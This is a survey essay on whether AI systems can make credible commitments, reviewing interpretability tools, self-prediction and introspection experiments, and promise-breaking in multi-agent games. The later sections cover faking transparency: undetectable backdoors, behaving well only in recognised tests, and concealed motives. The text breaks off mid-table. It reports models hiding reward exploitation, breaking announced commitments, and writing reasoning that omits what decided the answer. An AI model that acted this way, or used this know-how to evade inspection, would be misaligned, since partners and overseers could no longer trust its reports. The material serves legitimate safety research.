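The calculation about inspection errors in the section on partial transparency shows roughly how useful such rates would be. Suppose an oracle detected planned betrayals as often as it recovered these secrets, and wrongly accused 10% of honest systems. With the standard payoffs, an honest system would then expect 1.7. At a detection rate of 59%, a disguised defector would pass 41% of the time and expect 3 × 0.41 = 1.23, so honesty would be the better choice. At 21%, the defector would expect 3 × 0.79 = 2.37, so cheating would be better. If the temptation payoff were 12 instead of 3, cheating would be better at either rate. Recovering a secret word is a different task from detecting a planned betrayal, so the calculation shows only how much the usefulness of an imperfect reader depends on the stakes.

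It is also hard to tell what an oracle's correct answers are based on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. If so, the reader learns little that it couldn't have learned from the text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use a system that first reconstructs the text and a separate model that then answers questions about it, so a person can check what the answer is based on.

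*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to train a model to describe activations without giving it correct descriptions to learn from. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another copy tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, which encourages the first copy to include the information that matters most for recovering the activation. The versions evaluated in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

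One of their experiments resembles the commitment problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to adjust the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. The descriptions had therefore captured an influence on the decision that the model's answer left out.

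The tool also did well in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI auditors using the tool's descriptions could identify this hidden motive without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. But they didn't find significantly more of the individual behaviours. The result also depended on which layer they examined, since the motive appeared in descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the network but not in those of a layer two thirds of the way through.

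Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that a specialist has to interpret the output of the company's earlier tools. Anyone can read the new descriptions, but many of their claims about the text the model is processing are false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur at several tokens. Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the model intends.

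Descriptions may be most useful for improving tests. A reader that runs a copy of another system in a made-up situation needs to know whether the copy recognises the test. In ten of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed signs of such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never said that it recognised a test. The descriptions showed the same signs in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed recognition less often than the model stated it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

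### What a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that the model could report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how small changes in the activations at a given layer affect the model's tendency to say that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives each word a direction in the activations. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The part of the activations that these directions capture, which the researchers call the J-space, never accounts for more than 10% of the variation.

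This small part strongly influences what the model reports. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the J-space before the model answered. When they replaced it with "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. In a broader comparison, they divided the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part, which makes up about 93% of the representation.

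Silent reasoning seems to pass through the J-space too. When the researchers suppressed the J-space most heavily, the model's accuracy on questions that require two unspoken steps fell almost to zero, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative. If a system worked out a betrayal in several unspoken steps, some of the relevant concepts would probably appear in the J-space. The words "secretly" and "trick" appeared there in a model that others had trained to write malicious code.

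But a system can act on something without reasoning about it in this way. In one experiment, the model read a passage set in the past and had to predict the next word. It chose a past-tense verb, although the word "past" appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked when the events took place. A habit of defecting under certain conditions might also influence a system without appearing in the J-space, so an innocent-looking J-space doesn't rule one out. The method also reads only single-token words and finds little of use in the first third of the layers.

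Gurnee and colleagues also used their finding to train a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in the J-space, and suppressing them undid most of the improvement. Developers may therefore be able to narrow the gap between what a model would say and what governs its actions.

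### Networks designed to be read

Developers could also make the network itself easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, which leaves far fewer connections to understand. For each of several simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" networks that predict text about equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact made the network much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

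A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense networks.

These circuits are the best evidence so far that reading a network can help predict its behaviour, since a circuit that accounts for a task should also account for new examples of it. They also help a little to rule out exceptions, because a connection with zero weight transmits nothing, whatever the input, so each zero removes one way the network could behave unexpectedly. But the researchers showed that a circuit is sufficient by testing it on examples of its task, and the rest of the network could still affect the output on other inputs. The tasks are also far simpler than deciding whether to keep an agreement.

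*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses a 2019 argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that requiring a model to be readable may sacrifice little accuracy. For many prediction tasks, such as estimating which patients will return to hospital, so many different models may be about equally accurate that some are likely to be understandable. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially when systems compete and computing power is expensive. Gao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether readable networks can compete, because two networks that predict text equally well may cost very different amounts to train and run.

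A second possibility is to build a system from separate modules for different kinds of work, so that a reader could examine each one alone, which would be easier than following the whole. Leskelä objects that the parts of an effective agent probably can't be separated so cleanly. A module's behavior may depend on what the others send it, and a system could defect by using trustworthy modules deceptively. For example, if one module reports stock levels honestly and another decides when to request a report, a reader could certify the reporting module and still be misled by a report requested at a moment that suits the system.

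Leskelä conjectures that advanced systems might rebuild themselves to be readable for the sake of trade, but this could be hard to start. Suppose that being readable lowers a system's score by 0.5 points in each Prisoner's Dilemma it plays, and that two readable systems cooperate while any other pair defects. Two readable systems then get 1.5 each, two opaque ones get 0, and a readable system that meets an opaque one gets −0.5. It is an equilibrium for both systems to be readable, but also for both to be opaque, so no system gains by being the first to rebuild. Starting is easier when the parties act in turn because, as Schelling noted, only the second then needs to bind itself. A system that usually acts second could get 1.5 instead of 0 by becoming readable alone.

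Competition may still prevent this if opaque systems use what they save to outgrow the others. Leskelä adds that a compact design would not necessarily be readable. Even if intelligence has simple foundations, there may be many ways to build on them, none clearly the most efficient, so systems with the same foundations could differ a great deal.

### Readers and systems built differently

The differences between AI systems could also limit how well they read each other. Current tools mostly avoid this problem because the reader starts out as a version of the system it reads. Karvonen and colleagues adapted each oracle from the model whose activations it would interpret, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' describer and reconstructor both begin as copies of the model being read. A company that wanted to inspect a competitor's system this way would need all of its weights and would have to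 train a reader for it. Zhao and colleagues, however, report that compact readers built from a different model outperformed question-answering readers built from the model under study. A shared design may therefore help less than expected, at least among today's language models, which resemble each other far more than Leskelä's hypothetical systems might.

One way around the barrier that Leskelä considers is for systems that can read each other to vouch for one another. If A trusts B because they share many modules, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, A and C could communicate credibly through B. A would then also depend on B's honesty and judgement. Leskelä presents the idea only as a rough sketch.

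Another way for AI systems to verify each other's intentions is to build an arbiter with far more computing power than any of them. If several systems of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that none of the others had secretly biased it. The arbiter would only have to verify intentions, not punish anyone, which might make it acceptable to systems that disagree about what the rules should be. But it would have to keep growing as those systems did, and the agreements it made possible would have to be worth more than the resources it used. It might also be unable to read a complex network directly, and would then have to rely partly on the system's history and on small inconsistencies in that system's behaviour.

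### Delegating the commitment to something simpler

A system that nobody can read might instead delegate the decision to something that others can read. Economists have studied a version of this among firms. An owner who wants to deter competitors can hire a manager whose only task is to keep the company in the market, regardless of profits. Competitors then expect the manager to resist them even when resistance is expensive.

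AI systems could delegate to a short program, such as one that releases a payment once a sensor registers a delivery. Both sides could check every case of such a program, which they can't do for a large network. But the program controls only the payment. The opaque system that supplies the goods can still look for a way to satisfy the sensor without keeping the bargain, and if the goods have to meet a standard that no sensor can measure, something more capable must judge them. Leskelä also doubts that such mechanisms can represent most interesting agreements, and notes that simple triggers can misfire. For example, unusual weather has caused near-launches by setting off automatic warning systems for nuclear attack.

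A narrow AI agent could handle more complicated terms. Its owner could train it for one negotiation only and let the other side watch the training. But an agent that differs from its owner only in its goals is just as hard to read as the owner, so it would also have to be simpler. Leskelä points out that someone has to carry out what the agent agrees to. If that takes general competence, the job probably returns to the opaque owner, and the other side again has to trust that owner. The owner must also be unable to replace or overrule the agent afterwards.

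### Disagreement about whether reading will become reliable

One commenter on Leskelä's post expected large networks to be able to verify each other's commitments. The commenter suggested that scrutinising an advanced network may be easier than hiding intentions in it, and that the reader may not need to know much about how the network was trained. Some recent work is also optimistic, but about more limited goals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* anticipates considerable further improvement if researchers can find a better training task that scales up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use their descriptions to check, before Anthropic releases future models, whether those models recognise tests without saying so.

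Others are much more doubtful. A 2025 commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), is titled "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Zhao and colleagues, who themselves work on descriptions of activations, consider existing ones hard to trust in practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, identifies the more basic problem that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore judge explanations by indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

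The two sides disagree partly because they want to use these tools differently. An auditor looking for leads can tolerate many false ones, because it can check each by other means before acting. A partner about to make itself vulnerable needs a search that finds nothing to be evidence that nothing is hidden. Researchers can measure how often a tool misses secrets they planted, but not how often it misses exceptions that nobody knows about.

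The optimistic commenter originally thought that reading networks would make no practical difference, since a system could alter itself after the inspection or hand over to a successor. The commenter later decided that reading networks could support a commitment if the system first bound itself to use the network the other side inspected, for example through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite.

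## Experiments on how accurately models describe themselves

A partner that can't read a network can still ask it what it will do, and language models answer such questions fluently. But a system may sincerely describe one procedure while following another, and a partner that relies on the description then makes a mistake.

Such a system can still meet Leskelä's definition of commitment ability, because its partner's model of it matches its model of itself. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds only that errors in self-models should ideally be too small to affect bargaining much.

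How accurate A's self-description must be depends on the stakes. In the trust game used earlier, B gets 2 if it trusts A and A keeps its word, −1 if it trusts A and A cheats, and 0 if it refuses. If a sincere A describes itself correctly with probability p, B expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from trusting it, so B does better by trusting A than by refusing if p is above one third. If B loses 20 points instead of 1 when A cheats, p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

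A system can describe itself wrongly for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. It may have no access to the process that determines its behaviour, so it can only guess. Its disposition may shift with context, so that a description that is accurate in conversation is wrong when the system has to carry out the agreement. Or it may have an incentive to mislead. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a simpler failure, in which an agent sincerely promises something its deployment doesn't let it do. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can't keep a promise to follow up next week.

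### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. Before special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common behaviour. After training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, they did better, even on datasets outside the training data. A trained model also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could, which suggests that the first model was using information unavailable to an outsider.

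Predicting the second character of an answer is very different from predicting whether an agent will keep an agreement. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to test models' predictions of more consequential behaviour, including lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model behaved in a given way under various conditions and asked it to predict those rates. Their 12 entries included three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

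The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that predictions rose and fell exactly with behaviour, and 0 means that they had no linear relation to it.

| Whose answers predict the model's behaviour | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model's, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
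| Other models', about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better predictor than either, with a correlation of 0.53. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results, the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, while those of a separate model that read the same results reached 0.28. The leading models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones.

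These averages include behaviours on which models hardly differ, which leave little room for self-knowledge. Models differed most in an evaluation of whether agents break the policies they operate under, which is also the closest to a test of whether they would keep an agreement. There the correlation was 0.01 when predicting from a description and 0.11 when given the test questions, and the behaviour of other models did not help with prediction either. This may be partly because the predictors saw only the start of a long interaction.

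*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests models on their own arbitrary preferences, where general knowledge about AI gives little help, and reports evidence of genuine self-modelling. Both results could be right, since a model may have access to some of its preferences and still be unable to forecast how it will act under pressure.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains "privileged access" to one's own states with the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. A model without such access can still describe itself accurately from public evidence, but its answer adds nothing to what a partner could work out alone, and it can't reveal a hidden exception that has never affected the model's behaviour. One experiment seemed to show privileged access when a model correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words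 is, but another model could infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and text. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Describing a trained disposition

Some of the better evidence for self-knowledge comes from models that researchers have trained to have a new disposition. The researchers then know the right answer, and the model can't get it from general knowledge about AI systems. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking risky options. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that these models could describe the tendency when asked.

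Plunkett and colleagues (2025) used a stricter design. They trained models to choose between options by giving each feature a randomly generated weight, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Since the weights were random, nobody could have guessed them from the questions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) report in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

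A model's stored description of its own disposition can go out of date when further training changes that disposition. A partner might be satisfied with the description if the disposition were stable, but a model that correctly describes itself as cautious may be unable to identify the one condition under which it isn't.

### Noticing an internal state

Lindsey argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a report counts as introspection only if it is accurate and causally depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A transformer that was trained to call itself one is accurate, but it would say the same if it had another architecture. A commitment also needs causal dependence, because a system can deviate undetectably if its account of its intentions stays the same when they change. Lindsey also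 requires that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output, and that it represent the state as its own before putting it into words.

Lindsey tested how accurately models describe themselves by changing their activations directly. For each of 50 words, he recorded the pattern of activations that represented it, then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

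In most trials the model failed to detect the injected concept, though sometimes the concept appeared in its denial. When "ocean" was injected, it denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. An agent asked to describe its plans also gets no hint about what to look for.

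Lindsey also tested how a model reports its intentions. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the reply an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of its intention therefore drew on its earlier internal state, but anyone who can alter that state could make the model claim an intention it never formed.

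Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials with coherent answers, Qwen detected an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. The word "apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. The model seems to have detected an anomaly without identifying it. Even the detections call for caution, because at one setting the injected model also produced, 29% of the time, a claim that it felt as though it had hands.

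To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections. When "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular. This doesn't rule out introspection, but a partner told that "something is influencing me" would not learn whether the source is a hidden goal or an odd sentence in the prompt.

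A model's denial is also hard to interpret. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model carries an internal signal of the injection that weakens in the last layers, before the answer. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar when their models denied an injection. *Latent Introspection* also discusses other work in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

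### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a partner could ask to see it. To test whether this text reveals what actually influenced an answer, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) included a hint about the answer in the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A reader of the other traces would have seen a plausible argument that omitted the hint that decided the answer.

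*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured when a decision forms. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose a direction immediately, and recorded its preferences. This let them find the point after which its preferred move no longer changed.

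The agent's preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the agent also explicitly stated its chosen move, and in 99.87% of them the preference had settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. So for much of the trace, the agent wrote as if undecided after its preference had settled. The reasoning still affected the choice, however. Preferences changed six times on average before they settled, and when the researchers gave the agent reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed that reasoning.

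The experiment shows that the text lags behind the decision, but it does not show that the text is false. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, however, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. Larger models may behave differently, and an agent in a grid has no reason to hide anything.

### Announcing a move and then making it

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether nine models do what they announce, using six games in which individual and group interests can diverge. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, with model averages ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke their word 38.4% of the time when they could gain by doing so at the group's expense, and 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group.

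These rates overstate how readily the models break promises, because the experimenters chose each model's announcement and instructed it to maximise its own outcome. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 examine the explanations for 20,428 departures. For most of the models, most explanations showed little or no recognition that the model was breaking its word. Shi and colleagues interpret this as unreflective pursuit of payoffs, but they asked the models only for brief reasoning, so an explanation that doesn't mention the announcement is weak evidence that the model had overlooked it.

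In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move and then chose an action. How often a model did what it had announced depended heavily on the game, so its record in one kind of interaction is a poor guide to its honesty in another. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. It broke only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link but 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost for the rest. Llama-4-Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games.

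Whether an agent keeps its word is also separate from whether it cooperates. In the Diner's Dilemma, each of the five diners gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Llama agents playing among themselves mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they broke their word in 98.4% of cases but still earned 2.99 on average. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents, nearly all the agents began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. They never cooperated, but by the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully, and their trust ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5.

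Agents that believe others' announcements can score far worse than those around them. In a group with four Claude agents, a single Llama agent ordered the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the Claude agents kept ordering the expensive one. The Llama agent averaged 0.02 points and the Claude agents averaged 2.62, a gap that lasted all ten rounds. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing the others.

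Two other studies went beyond small matrix-like games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked promises in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, and found that models broke promises to support an ally or join an attack more often than other kinds of promises. *Lumen-bench* (2026) compared what models said with the software tools they used. An AI judge found that models combined the harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection in 8.57% of the 16,822 cases where they made a substantive tool call in response to a harmful request. For Llama-4-Scout, the share was about half. Someone who read only the text would have counted these cases as refusals.

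### Whether training makes self-reports more accurate

Training can substantially improve self-reports on the task it covers. Binder and colleagues' models improved on new datasets, though by different amounts for different properties of their answers. For injected concepts, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a result by Rivera and Africa (2026), who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms. This is a large gain over Lindsey's 20%, but the new concepts were still tested by injection.

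Singh and colleagues caution that such training may give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing a general ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that such a mechanism can have wider use. Researchers altered simple internal signals in models and trained the models to report them. The parts of the network responsible for these reports also helped, to a moderate degree, in reporting signals that arose on their own.

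The results are less encouraging for the behaviours most relevant to agreements. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the gains did not transfer broadly to other behaviours or to more abstract questions. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date. A developer would have to measure a model again after training and check its self-description against the new measurements.

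This limits what training can do for commitment. A developer can collect records of routine trades, but not of how a system acts the one time betrayal would win nearly everything. Training on easier cases would have to improve self-prediction in that one, and gains have been weakest in this kind of generalization. Training that changes behaviour along with the description may still be useful, however. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (see the previous section), training a model to state ethical principles also improved its conduct. If training brings behaviour closer to the model's description, the description becomes more accurate even though the model has learned nothing about itself.

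### Telling the causes of a wrong report apart

A mismatch between what a model says about itself and what it does doesn't show why the two differ. To test whether a model has access to a fact about itself, researchers need a fact that they control and that nobody could guess, as in Plunkett and colleagues' random weights or Lindsey's injections. If the model's report changes when the fact changes, the model has some access to it. Otherwise, the model may lack access or may be suppressing the information, as the signals that fade in the last layers suggest. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking inside the network whether the decision and the report about it share the same computation. Because this test doesn't depend on what the report says, a suppressed or dishonest answer would not invalidate it.

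Detecting a disposition that shifts with context requires comparing the same agent at several moments, which the three stages in *When Agents Lie* make possible. Where models broke their announcements most often, they had privately planned to do so in more than 90% of cases. They had described their intentions accurately in private and misreported them in public, which suggests that they had an incentive to misreport, not that they lacked access to their intentions. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements followed such a plan. It mostly announced what it planned and then changed course after seeing the others' announcements, so in those cases a partner who had read its private plan would still have been wrong about its action.

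*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports experiments that varied models' incentive to misdescribe their own moves. A model sent its opponent a message about its move either before or after the opponent chose, and a false message could influence the opponent only if it came first. Of 18 models, 11 sent messages that contradicted their own moves significantly more often when the message came first. Ignorance of their own future moves would not by itself produce this difference, but changing the order also changes the situation the model is responding to.

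Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that incentive and ignorance can both make a model's self-description inaccurate. Models rated their own harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general, a flattering bias that correlations alone don't reveal. The researchers also used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which, so they can admit something without being identified with it. The models' answers didn't improve, as they should have if the models had known the truth and been reluctant to state it. Reluctance may therefore explain why the models' estimates were too low, but not why they were so poor at predicting when they would misbehave.

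Each of these comparisons relies on an answer that the model has no reason to distort. The private plans in *When Agents Lie* are also text written by a model, and Shi and colleagues note that they may not reflect the computation behind the action. An agent that expected someone to compare its plan with its announcement would have a reason to make them match, and its later betrayal would then look like a change of mind.

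## Experiments and proofs on faking transparency

An inaccurate self-description can mislead a partner by accident, but a system that intends to cheat can also tamper with what its partner will inspect. It might hide an exception in its weights, behave well only during tests, write reassuring reasoning, hand over a document that manipulates its reader, or alter its surroundings before the inspection. Researchers have proved theorems about hidden exceptions and measured how well models recognise tests, but there is much less evidence about manipulative documents and altered surroundings.

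### A hidden exception in an inspected network

A model with a planted backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular kind of input, called a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case loan applications to approve or reject. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It could then sell this service to applicants.

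The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor. The first covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. Any classifier has a backdoored version that differs from it on some inputs, but nobody without the key can find even one of those inputs in feasible computing time. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that internet security already relies on.

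The other result covers a bank that has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model, one built on a technique called Random Fourier Features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random neurons. No efficient test can detect a backdoor in these models noticeably better than guessing. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as finding a faint pattern in random data, are too hard for any efficient algorithm, which many cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The dishonest company can use the agreed training method and data and still plant the backdoor by controlling the random numbers used in training.

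A partner who receives a system's weights therefore can't rely on full access to rule out an exception. If the partner has limited computing power, replacing an honest network of these kinds with a backdoored one is close to an undetectable deviation. The theorem doesn't show that a large language model could carry such a backdoor. Someone with the key also has to get the trigger into the system's input at the right moment, which is harder if the partner controls that input.

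*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a weakness, pointed out by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, in one of the two 2022 constructions. An outsider can efficiently find altered inputs that work better than those the key provides, so the key gives its holder no special power. The paper also extends undetectability to restricted deep networks, in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much. Even unlimited computing power would barely help a reader tell a backdoored network of this kind from an honest one.

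The secret in this case lets its holder turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, which could let a forbidden input pass as a permitted one. Honestly trained networks of this form also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The backdoored network is dangerous because its trainer knows the secret, which can't be learned by reading the weights.

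### Removing an exception without finding it

The partner could verify the training instead of the finished model. If the trainer must prove that it followed the agreed method using random numbers supplied by the partner, it can't plant a backdoor through those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This check also helps much less when the trainer supplies expertise as well as computing power. Training the model a little more after delivery may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

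Another reply is to remove backdoors without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add 20 and 30, a user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two answers. If all three answers are right, the last is 50. The program never receives the question "20 + 30", so an exception planted there has no effect. Each attempt succeeds about 61% of the time (0.85³), and a user who repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common answer will almost certainly be right.

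This works because the answer to one addition follows from the answers to others. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Decisions about whether to keep an agreement probably lack this structure, since what a system should do in one situation rarely follows from what it should do in randomly chosen others. A bank can also apply the procedure to a classifier it runs itself, but B doesn't run A, so A would have to agree to run a cleaned version of itself and B would have to check that it did.

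*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender that receives a model and a single input at the time of use and must determine whether that input is a trigger. The attacker may change the model in any way that alters its output on the trigger and on at most a small fraction of inputs overall. The defender can detect triggers efficiently for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some classes, such as decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is easier than learning. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of manageable size, which is about as general as ordinary software.

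The setting also favours the defender in that the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues explain that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. A system that plans to break an agreement, however, could choose when to break it.

### Good behaviour during tests

A system can deceive a partner who tests it even if nobody has planted an exception. If it recognises the tests and behaves well in them, it can deviate undetectably in any situation it recognises as real.

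*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best.

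| Models | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Four open models | 0.78 | 0.81 |

These scores are somewhat uncertain. The models judged real conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more natural than those by other models, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in judgements. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answered honestly. A model could hide its awareness of tests by giving wrong answers, and nobody has checked whether any do.

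B could respond by running many varied tests at unpredictable times. A rough calculation, not a published result, shows how much this helps. It assumes that A's impression of how test-like a situation is follows one bell curve for tests and another of the same width for real situations. A betrays B only when a situation seems real enough, and sets that threshold so that it has a 90% chance of passing all of B's tests. The table shows the share of real situations in which A could then betray B.

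| A's recognition score | B runs 1 test | B runs 100 independent tests |
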